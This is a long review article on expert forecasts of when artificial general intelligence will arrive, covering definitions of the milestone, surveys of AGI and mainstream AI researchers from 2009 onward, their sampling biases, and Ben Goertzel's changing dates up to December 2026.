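# Expert forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and how they have fared since 2009

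## What a forecast of AGI says, and what had been predicted before 2009

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, unlike a program that can only play chess or read X-rays. Researchers have been predicting when it will arrive since the 1950s. Since 2009, predictions have come from polls at small conferences, surveys of thousands of machine-learning researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of companies building AI systems. They range from "it is already here" to "never". Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast the technology will advance, but a good deal of it arises because people define AGI differently or express their uncertainty in different ways.

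### An old aim and a newer name

The founders of AI wanted general intelligence from the start. Bergmann and Downie (2024) recount in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually taken as the origin of the term "artificial intelligence", rested on the conjecture that a machine can simulate any feature of intelligence that is described precisely enough. Progress towards general intelligence stalled. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes the early AI researcher Nils Nilsson as saying that the field turned from "general problem-solving systems" to "expert programs" during the 1970s, partly because general systems proved "very hard" to build. The expert programs made money. One that configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company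 an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

Anyone who still wanted to build the general kind was an outsider. In the early 2000s talk of it "would put you on the lunatic fringe", according to a quotation in the encyclopedia article *Shane Legg*. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on such systems under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and, as he recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". It later emerged that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on the risks of future technology. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but philosophers already used that for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really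 has one. Its opposite, "weak AI", also seemed an unfair description of a program as good at chess as Deep Blue. Goertzel was never fully happy with "general" either, since no real system will be equally good at everything.

The researchers who adopted the name AGI formed a small community with its own conference, and a survey of 21 participants at the 2009 meeting was the first in which they gave dates for its arrival as a group. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue of twenty such polls, points out that AGI researchers probably have the most relevant expertise but also the strongest bias toward early dates. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

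### One word, several milestones

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Forecasters have therefore each picked a milestone. The oldest is the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge conversing with it takes it for a human.

Most large surveys use "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead, but the term has two different meanings. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's poll of 2012–13, defined it as a machine that can do the work of most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The surveys of machine-learning researchers that began in 2016 use a much stricter definition, under which unaided machines must accomplish *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also include "full automation of labour" (FAOL), which arrives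 when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people.

Legg now uses a lower threshold. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI also covers exceptional feats, such as devising a new scientific theory. Legg would consider a milestone reached only if a system passed a broad suite of cognitive tasks and teams of people then failed to find a weak spot after months of full access to its workings.

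An imagined system shows how much these differ. Suppose it runs in a data centre, has no body and works through a screen and keyboard. It can learn an unfamiliar card game, plan a house move or sort out a tax return as well as an ordinary person, and it knows far more chemistry than almost anyone. It costs $200 an hour to run. It answers difficult questions in two seconds without a mistake, so a judge can tell almost at once that it is not human. Suppose also that nobody knows how to build a robot that lays bricks or nurses a patient as well as a human does.

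| Milestone | What it takes | The imagined system |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass as a human in conversation | Fails, because it is too good |
| HLMI, looser version | Do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Arguable: it depends how many professions need a body |
| HLMI, stricter version | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Fails on physical work, and on price for many desk tasks |
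| FAOL | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply | Fails while bricklaying and nursing are out of reach |
| Minimal AGI | Do the cognitive things people can typically do | Meets it |

Respondents to the 2009 survey had raised the possibility of the Turing test result, which may look contrived. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports one expert's view that Nobel-quality science would be easier for a machine than the Turing test, since to pass the test it must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another thought the machine would also have to fake human irrationality and emotion. So specialists already disagreed in 2009 about the order of the milestones.

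The survey defines FAOL by whether machines *could be built* to do the work, and tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Bricklaying would count as automatable if cheap robot bricklayers were possible, even if builders' unions kept every one of them off the site. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, therefore misdescribes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Slow adoption also can't explain why the researchers surveyed in 2023 put FAOL at 2116 and strict HLMI at 2047. That gap has more to do with how the questions were worded.

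AGI has many other definitions. OpenAI's charter, quoted by Bergmann and Downie, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, collects more concrete tests in *What is AGI?* (2013). Goertzel proposed that a robot should enrol at a university, attend classes as human students do and earn a degree. Nilsson wanted machines to do the jobs people are employed to do.

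Some forecasters don't define AGI. Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody can say in advance what would make the prediction correct. The expert panel LEAP, by contrast, specifies a system that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work tasks for at most five times the human cost.

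The same looseness affects claims about the present. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test. Legg said that month that it was too early to declare AGI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The new institute, which Legg helps direct, defines AGI as a system with *all* the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Huang and Legg might agree on exactly what current models can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

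### Dates and probabilities

A date alone is hard to interpret, even when the milestone is clear. Someone who says "2040" may mean the most likely year, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, or the year by which they are almost certain it will have arrived. AI Impacts finds three early polls that asked for a prediction but not a confidence level, and concludes that it is unclear how respondents interpreted the question. Most later surveys avoid this problem by asking for the years by which respondents see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of arrival.

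Suppose a person gives 2020, 2040 and 2075 as the years by which AGI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. (These were the median answers for the Turing test in the 2009 survey.) If AGI has not arrived by 2020, that is consistent with the forecast, which gave this outcome a 90% chance, but the person should still update slightly. The 10 percentage points assigned to the years up to 2020 are gone, and 40 of the remaining 90 fall between 2020 and 2040. The chance of arrival by 2040 therefore becomes 40/90, or about 44%, and the chance by 2075 becomes 80/90, or about 89%. If the probability is spread evenly between 2040 and 2075, the new 50% year is roughly 2044.

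A forecaster who has learned only that AGI hasn't arrived yet should move the predicted date back by about four years. A delay of that size is not evasion, but a delay of twenty years would need some other explanation.

Forecasts like this can still be scored. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. On whether AGI would arrive by 2020, the person above scores 0.1² = 0.01, and someone who had said 90% scores 0.81. But AGI gives forecasters only one event to be scored on. If twenty colleagues all gave 10% by 2020, the fact that it didn't arrive by then is a single test of a shared opinion, and it is very little evidence about whether 10% was the right number.

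A group's median date is usually the middle one of its members' 50% years. If five people answer 2028, 2035, 2045, 2090 and "never", the median is 2045. It would stay at 2045 if the fourth person had said 2500, which is why survey authors like it: extreme answers can't drag it about, and "never" does no damage, whereas it would make an average impossible. The price is that the median hides how widely the group is split. The 10%, 50% and 90% medians also come from three separate rankings, so the resulting set of dates may not match the view of any actual respondent. (Some large surveys instead average everyone's full probability curves and read off where the average crosses 50%, which can give a different year.)

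### What people had predicted by 2009

The prediction that critics quote most is by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who said machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online list, dates it to 1965 and marks it as failed in 1985. Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 and doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because Simon says in the same passage that people will keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. This is only a partial defence, because in economics a worker can be worse than a machine at every task and still have a comparative advantage in the tasks where the shortfall is smallest. Simon was moderate about which jobs people would hold in twenty years, but he still predicted that machines would be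 able to do all of them.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, worded his forecasts more carefully. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between 1972 and 1989. This guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought likelier than not. In 1962 his guess was 1978. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far beyond any human at every intellectual activity, before the twentieth century ended. By 1970 his date was about 1994, give or take ten years. The 1965 statement is a probability forecast of just over 50%, so the lack of such a machine by 2001 counts against it but doesn't refute it. The shift in his dates is more telling, because his central estimate moved about 15 years later between 1959 and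 1970, which means he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had 11 years earlier.

The most extreme prediction of the period may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Muehlhauser gives several reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky vehemently denied it at the time and later said it was made up. Another researcher whom the reporter had interviewed complained of imaginary quotes and of demonstrations that never took place, and the article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong. The Archive lists the quotation under Minsky's name without mentioning his denial. Minsky was certainly an optimist, but a prediction he made in 1967 allowed much more time. He wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially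 solved" within a generation.

Not everyone shared the optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines outsmarting people was "a long way in the future" and might never happen. In 1977 John McCarthy, the workshop's organiser, gave a reporter an estimate of "five to 500 years".

The best evidence on what the wider field believed is a poll from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when a computing system would have adult human intelligence, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose between 20 and 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. The middle respondent falls in the second group, and AI Impacts records the median as 50 years, or 2022. This figure is coarse because respondents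 seem to have had only five options, so some who ticked 50 years may have been thinking of 35, as Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism*. Even so, the median was further off than in almost every survey since, which typically have medians of 30 to 40 years.

This conflicts with the popular belief that early experts were uniformly rash. Sixty-three people answered Michie's question, while the standard collection of early predictions contains only eleven others from before 1980. Those eleven were public statements, and a researcher who thinks AGI is at least a century away has little reason to say so publicly. The poll can't establish what the field thought in 1957, because by 1972 its members had seen fifteen years of slow progress. Michie himself placed little weight on the numbers, writing that with no objective basis for prediction it was "only possible to record samples of subjective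 opinion".

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey until 2005. That year, 26 contributors to reports on emerging technologies, few of them AI specialists, gave a median estimate of 2085 for machines functionally equivalent to the brain. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein posted a one-line question online, and the 888 replies had a median somewhere between 2030 and 2050.

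AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth for the workshop's fiftieth anniversary, came between the two. An informal poll there included the question of when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the answers, 41% were "more than 50 years" and another 41% were "never". Goertzel and colleagues describe those polled as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers, but AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Muehlhauser's view that many were probably students, and that some may have read "every aspect" as including consciousness. Nobody seems to know how many people took part. Goertzel and colleagues are wrong to say that the poll broadly agrees with their own finding that many informed people expect AGI around the middle of this century, since at most 18% of the answers at AI@50 put it within fifty years.

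## What AGI researchers expected in 2009 and the years just after

AGI researchers held their second conference in Washington, DC, in March 2009. Ben Goertzel, his father Ted Goertzel (a sociologist) and Seth Baum (who studies catastrophic risks) used it to collect forecasts of when AGI would arrive. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) adapted its questionnaire from a similar one that climate researchers had used to gather experts' judgments about how airborne particles affect the climate.

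### The AGI-09 survey

Twenty-one people filled in the survey. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at large corporations, one was an administrator at a non-profit and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. The answers weren't anonymous, so the team could email each person follow-up questions, and 18 replied, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which describes a later and larger survey.

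The questionnaire covered four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of eight or nine), doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing the human level. For each one, participants gave a best estimate and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of success. The best estimate is usually read as the 50% year. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* checks this reading against the individual answers and finds that it fits all but, apparently, one participant.

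Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, list the medians for the first three milestones:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade schoolwork | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

The 10% column has the same year for three milestones. This may be because people who imagined early success expected a general breakthrough, after which a machine would pass all three within a few years.

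The best available figures for superhuman intelligence are second-hand. The writer Nader Elhefnawy read the best estimates off a chart that Goertzel and colleagues published in 2010, and counted eleven participants who expected it by the 2040s and nine who answered "never", with almost nobody in between. If the count is right, the median falls in the 2040s or earlier, but it would have moved past 2050 if one of the eleven had answered "never" instead.

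Participants agreed more about the Turing test. By Elhefnawy's count, 15 of the 21 expected a machine to pass it by the 2040s. Even the most pessimistic participants gave at least a 10% chance that a machine would reach some of the milestones within a few decades. One participant predicted that in thirty years computers would probably do virtually all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers "for pennies an hour".

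### Which milestone comes first

In the median forecasts, AI would do third-grade schoolwork first, then pass the Turing test, then produce Nobel-quality science. Participants disagreed about that order, except that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before the other three.

Baum and the Goertzels were surprised, because human development might suggest that Nobel-level science would take much longer than ordinary conversation. Every scientist learned to talk decades before doing any science. Several participants thought machines would develop differently. Two considered the Turing test harder than Nobel-quality work, and Goertzel and colleagues quote another who pointed out that human minds "bore easily", wander off task and care about sexual attraction. A machine would need to imitate these traits to pass as human, but they don't help with science.

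Another participant doubted the third-grade milestone, arguing that better language processing might get a program through a third-grade exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". More generally, a milestone is useful as a warning of approaching general intelligence only if the machine that reaches it also has the other abilities that a human at that level would have.

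The Turing test question was ambiguous because people use the name for several different tests. When some participants asked which one was meant, the researchers told them to think of a one-hour conversation rather than a five-minute one, since a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. They gave this advice aloud, and only to those who asked. Nobody knows which test the others had in mind, so the 2040 median may combine forecasts for tests of quite different difficulty.

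### Money and methods

The team also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Most participants moved their dates by only a few years. (Because of a typing error, some copies of the questionnaire said $1 billion, so people were not all answering the same question.)

Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated and capable researchers, and that money couldn't speed these up. One compared AGI to a series of tools, each built with the one before, so that even a crash programme would have to wait for every generation to mature. Others expected the money to do harm. One wrote that scholars "would focus on making money and administration", and another feared that rich funders would suppress dissent in the field. Several preferred modest grants to many groups following different approaches.

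Goertzel and colleagues argue that these views are probably sincere, since the people expressing them would have gained most from the money. That is a fair point about their honesty but weaker evidence that they were right, because a small and poorly funded community has its own reasons to believe that small groups with good ideas will do the decisive work.

A strong majority of participants favoured an "integrative design" that combines several approaches. The questionnaire also listed seven single approaches: neural networks, probability theory, uncertain logic, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory and nonlinear dynamical systems. Probability theory did best among these, but none had strong support from more than a few people. Several participants recalled well-funded projects that had followed a single paradigm and failed, such as Japan's Fifth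 Generation programme of the 1980s, which tried to build computers around logical inference. There was also a technical case for combining methods. In 2009 a neural network could learn to recognise handwriting but could not carry out a long chain of deductions, while a logic program could do the deductions but had to be given its facts by hand. The integrative option was easy to agree with, though, since two people could both choose it and disagree about every component.

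Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put a similar question to a larger group in 2012–13 and let people tick as many approaches as they liked. They report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms taken from neuroscience with 42% each. Artificial neural networks had 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Those three are the main ingredients of today's large language models. About a third of respondents ticked "other method(s) currently completely unknown".

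### The polls of 2011 and 2012

Goertzel ran a shorter poll with the writer James Barrat after the AGI-11 conference. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 of the more than 200 people registered replied by email. Nearly half of those who replied expected AGI before 2030, and nearly 90% expected it before 2100. These forecasts look earlier than those from 2009, but the two sets are hard to compare because the later poll asked about AGI "however I define it".

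In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, polled attendees at its Winter Intelligence conference about machine intelligence. Thirty-five people responded, a rate of about 41%. Only eight worked mainly in AI and robotics. Another eight were in computer science and engineering, six were philosophers, and the rest came from fields ranging from physics to literature. The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can replace humans in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median estimates were 2028 for a 10% chance that such a machine would exist, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%.

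A quarter of the 50% years were 2040 or earlier and a quarter were 2080 or later, with one answer of 3050. Sandberg and Bostrom describe their respondents as "somewhat more pessimistic" than those at AGI-09, especially in the 90% years. Some of that difference probably comes from the surveys' differing definitions, because a machine could hold an hour's conversation and still do worse than people at many of the tasks that the Oxford form covers.

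Respondents to the Oxford survey also estimated the chance that IBM's computer Watson would beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median estimate was 64.5%, and Watson won. On the squared-error score described earlier, that forecast gets 0.355² ≈ 0.13, which is better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. This is mildly to the group's credit, but a forecast of one quiz match a month ahead is a poor guide to how well anyone can forecast forty years ahead.

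Respondents also named achievements that would convince them human-level AI was at most five years away, such as winning an Oxford Union-style debate, emulating a dog's whole brain, building a machine with the mind of a toddler, and creating AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. People who gave similar dates could evidently have very different ideas of what the last few years before human-level AI would look like.

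The earliest predicted arrival dates from these years came from Alexander Kruel's interviews with 37 experts about the risks of AI, which began in 2011. His index, *Interview series on risks from AI*, lists Shane Legg, the neural-network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, Nils Nilsson and the mathematician Timothy Gowers among them. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives median dates of 2025, 2035 and 2070 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI.

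There are two reasons not to read much into the fifteen-year gap between Kruel's 2035 and Oxford's 2050. First, Kruel asked about an easier milestone, an AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, "perhaps unevenly". The question didn't require common sense or social skills, which the Oxford form did. Second, only 20 of the 37 interviewees gave a full set of numbers. People with a clear expectation are probably more willing to name a year than people who think the timing is unclear, so the median may describe the views of the more confident half.

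### Did AGI researchers really give earlier dates?

All these polls drew on people already interested in AGI, who may expect it sooner than other experts do. Müller and Bostrom made a comparison possible by asking both kinds of expert the same question, using their looser version of HLMI. They approached four groups: people at two AGI conferences held together in Oxford in December 2012 (AGI-12), people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), and the hundred most cited living authors in AI (TOP100).

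| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-12 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| PT-AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| EETN | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

(The catalogue that AI Impacts keeps has 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the TOP100 group. Those are the figures for all respondents, and anyone who relies on them will conclude that AGI researchers and leading AI authors agreed on 2040.)

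The AGI group's 50% year was the earliest, at 2040, ten years before that of the most cited authors (the TOP100). Sandberg and Bostrom had noticed that people answering such questions typically round to whole decades. If they did so here, ten years is the smallest difference that most respondents would express. The gaps at 10% and 90% were two years and five years. The averages of the 50% years were almost identical, at 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the TOP100. With only 29 replies from the TOP100, this poll offers at most weak evidence that AGI researchers were more optimistic.

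Later writers often cite 2040, the overall median for a 50% chance, as the view of "AI experts". But the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and the other three groups all had medians of 2048 or 2050. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* also leaves answers of "never" out of its averages. If it leaves them out of its medians too, counting them as later than any date would hardly change the 50% year, because only seven people answered "never" there. At 90%, 28 people did, about one in six, and counting them the same way would push the median beyond 2075.

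The groups differed far more about what would happen after HLMI. The median AGI respondent gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of HLMI, while the median TOP100 respondent gave 50%. The groups also differed on whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. In the AGI group, 46% thought it might contribute a lot to HLMI, compared with none of the TOP100 group.

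Other evidence points to a larger gap in dates. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts a collection of individual predictions, including Kruel's interviews, by the forecaster's occupation. The most optimistic AGI researchers gave dates only about five years earlier than the most optimistic people elsewhere in AI, but among the least optimistic the gap was sixty years or more. The reason may be that every part of AI has enthusiasts but AGI research has few sceptics. However, the collection consists partly of public statements, so it over-represents people who like making them.

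The clearest comparison comes from a survey that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran in the summer of 2018. They approached randomly chosen attendees at two large mainstream AI conferences in Stockholm and at a conference on human-level AI in Prague, which included that year's AGI conference. They got 119 complete replies from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. They avoided the term AGI and asked when AI could do a given share of the tasks that people are paid for, at least as well as a typical human. The overall median estimate was 32.5 years for a 50% chance of a single broadly capable system that could do 90% of these tasks.

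They then fitted a regression to the logarithm of each person's 50% answer, controlling for job, region and gender. For a system able to do 90% of tasks, attending the Prague conference had a coefficient of −0.687. If the logarithms are natural, Prague attendees expected to wait e^(−0.687) ≈ 0.50 times as long as otherwise similar people in Stockholm. For a system able to do 99% of tasks, the factor was 0.46. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. So by 2018, researchers at the AGI end of the field typically expected to wait about half as long as their mainstream colleagues.

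Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that the Prague attendees were less uncertain, but this may not be a separate finding. They measured uncertainty as the number of years between a person's 10% and 90% answers, so anyone who halves all three waits also halves that gap. For the 90% system, the factor for uncertainty was 0.49, almost the same as the factor for the wait.

### The 2018 Prague poll

The companies GoodAI and SingularityNET ran their own poll at the same Prague conference, which attracted more than 500 people according to GoodAI's *HLAI Conference*. GoodAI was the local host, and Goertzel was SingularityNET's chief executive. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) reports that 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within ten years, another 28% expected it to take twenty, and 2% thought it would never exist. That puts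 the median between 2028 and 2038. A very rough calculation from Gruetzemacher's figures, halving a wait of about 35 years, gives the mid-2030s for the same crowd.

The poll was casual, and GoodAI's *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018) calls it a "practice survey". The published summaries omit how many people took part and what the remaining third answered, and they differ on the wording of the most popular option. Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) gives it as "five to ten years", which would mean that anyone expecting AGI sooner had to choose another option.

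Speakers' forecasts at the conference varied more than the percentages suggest. Ryota Kanai, who runs the AI company Araya, said 2030, and Tomas Mikolov of Facebook guessed fifty years. Kenneth Stanley of Uber's AI laboratory said "between 20 and 2,000 years", and Goertzel said less than ten years.

Goertzel took the results as a sign that "an increasing number of experts" expected AGI sooner than people commonly think. A single poll can't show an increase, and comparing the results with those from AGI-11 doesn't show much of one. In 2011, nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030. In Prague seven years later, 37% expected it by 2028, and if the 28% who chose the following decade are spread evenly across it, about 43% expected it by 2030. Roughly the same share of a similar crowd therefore expected AGI by the same date, which is what we would expect if nothing had happened to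 change their minds. AGI researchers have been accused of pushing their date back by a year every year, but they did not do so over this short period, at least.

### Who was asked, and who answered

The AGI-09 survey's median of 2040 for the Turing test would be imprecise even if its 21 respondents had been a random sample. With the answers sorted from earliest to latest, the usual 95% interval for the median runs from the sixth to the sixteenth. By Elhefnawy's count, the sixteenth answer was 2050 or later, or "never", so the interval extends at least ten years past the median.

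None of these early samples was random, and people who choose to work on AGI tend to expect it sooner, so the AGI polls are all biased toward early dates. A larger poll of the same conference would have made the median more precise but would not have removed this bias.

A second selection effect arises when people decide whether to answer the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at PT-AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's poll. He told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. If many sceptics reacted as Dreyfus did, the published dates are too early. Müller and Bostrom tried to check this by pressing 28 randomly chosen non-respondents from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups for an answer, but only three gave one. The two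 from the TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it 55 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found "no support" for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies are too few to test it.

The polls also share respondents and organizers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* notes that many of the people polled at Oxford in 2011 had been at AGI-09, and that some of Müller and Bostrom's respondents belonged to more than one of their four groups; these people answered once but were counted in each group. Goertzel helped to run the AGI polls of 2009 and 2011, and his company helped to run the one in Prague. Several of these surveys agree on dates near 2040 partly because the same few hundred people, who read each other's work and met every year, were answering the same question again.

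## Ben Goertzel's dates and his case for them

Goertzel helped run these polls and has also given his own dates since 2006. He has spent those years trying to build AGI, so his forecasts come with a theory of how to do it, and several depend on someone funding the work.

### Two decades of dates

Goertzel gave a talk in 2006 titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The Singularity, a term popularized by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, is the point at which machines advance technology faster than people can follow. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Goertzel told the audience that he had seven years left. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the event, also reported his caveat that it would take ten years only if people really tried.

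Goertzel remembers making a more modest claim. When the podcaster Liron Shapira asked him in 2026, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, whether he had been about a decade early, he answered that he had given a few talks in those years titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". Human-level AGI is an easier milestone than the Singularity, and Goertzel expects it to come a few years earlier, so a Singularity in 2016 would have required AGI by about 2013 or 2014. He gave a 2014 book of essays almost the same title, *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*, which points to 2024 if the ten years are counted from publication. The roadmap for OpenCog, the open-source project through which he was trying to build AGI, listed "Full-On Human Level AGI" for 2019–2021.

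Goertzel gave his most precise date as a joke. On the last day of the 2018 Prague conference, speakers offered dates "almost entirely for fun", according to the World Economic Forum. Goertzel said human-level AI "will occur on December 8, 2026, which will be my 60th birthday", and that he would hold it back until then for the sake of the party. His serious answer at the same conference was "less than ten years", meaning before August 2028.

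Two years later he said that human-level AGI was between five and twenty years away, and that his own company could "fairly likely" get there in five to seven years "if we can accumulate reasonable funding" (Mind Matters, *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?*, 2020).

In March 2024, Goertzel told a conference in Panama that human-level AGI was "quite plausible" within "the next three to eight years". He thought 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible. Live Science put the earliest of those years in its headline, *AI singularity may come in 2027*. Late in 2024, he estimated "three to five years" in TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’* and said that one or two years wasn't impossible.

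Only one of these statements comes with a probability. In a podcast conversation about a paper he published in 2023, Goertzel gave AGI a "60/40 chance" of arriving within five years, according to a machine-generated summary on the site TubeGraph. If he meant 60% by 2028, his squared-error score will be 0.16 if AGI arrives by then and 0.36 if it doesn't.

Goertzel gave two different estimates in 2026. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, a column of 26 January, Goertzel (2026) called a breakthrough to human-level AGI that year "possible, not probable, in my view, but totally possible". Press reports correctly give his best guess in the column, which was that the breakthrough would come "in 2027-28 rather than 2026". In the interview with Shapira, which apparently came later, judging by the models they discuss, he agreed that 2029 was still a good estimate and said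 that it might be 2027 or might slip to 2032.

| When he said it | Date it implies | Condition | On 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 talk | 2016, for the Singularity | "If we really tried" | Passed; he says the effort wasn't made |
| OpenCog roadmap | 2019–2021 | None in the milestone | Missed |
| 2014 book | 2024, for the Singularity | "If we really really try" | Passed |
| 2018, in jest | 8 December 2026 | None | Two days to go |
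| 2018, seriously | Before August 2028 | None | Open |
| 2020, for the field | 2025–2040 | None | Open |
| 2020, for his own company | 2025–2027 | "Reasonable funding" | Open until mid-2027 |
| March 2024 | 2027–2032, likeliest 2029 or 2030 | None | Open |
| Late 2024 | 2027–2029 | None | Open |
| January 2026 | 2027–28 | None | Open |
| Later in 2026 | 2029, or 2027 to 2032 | None | Open |

The milestone is human-level AGI unless the table gives another. Goertzel rarely defines the term when he gives a date, so his forecasts may not all use the same test for it.

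The old complaint that AGI is always ten years off is about right for Goertzel between 2006 and 2018, because in those twelve years his estimated wait shrank only from ten years to "less than ten". Learning only that AGI had not arrived would have justified moving his predicted date much less. In the eight years since 2018, his estimate has moved only from some time before August 2028 to about 2029, so the wait has shortened mostly because time has passed. His two answers from 2026 are a year or two apart, well within the five-year range he gave Shapira, and the difference probably reflects how loosely he picks a year more than any change of mind.

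In February 2026 he also made a narrower forecast, that AI would overtake people at high-level strategic thinking about markets in roughly two years, according to CoinDesk's *The human brain's edge is fading* (2026). He said his own trading project was already good at predicting how much the price of bitcoin would swing, but people were still better at imaginative long-term thinking.

### The birthday date

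Goertzel's date of 8 December 2026 is two days away at the time of writing. He had in effect withdrawn it by January, when he said a breakthrough in 2026 was not probable, and nothing he has said since suggests that he thinks AGI has arrived early. In September the journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, asked him about GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that had just prompted Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman to announce AGI's arrival. Goertzel, who was using the model, found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself and lacked a creative spark.

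Whether Goertzel is right depends on which test is used. The AGI Society, which he leads, compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the decades. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with no instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The organisation behind the puzzles warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, and a model without a body cannot pass Goertzel's own robot-student test.

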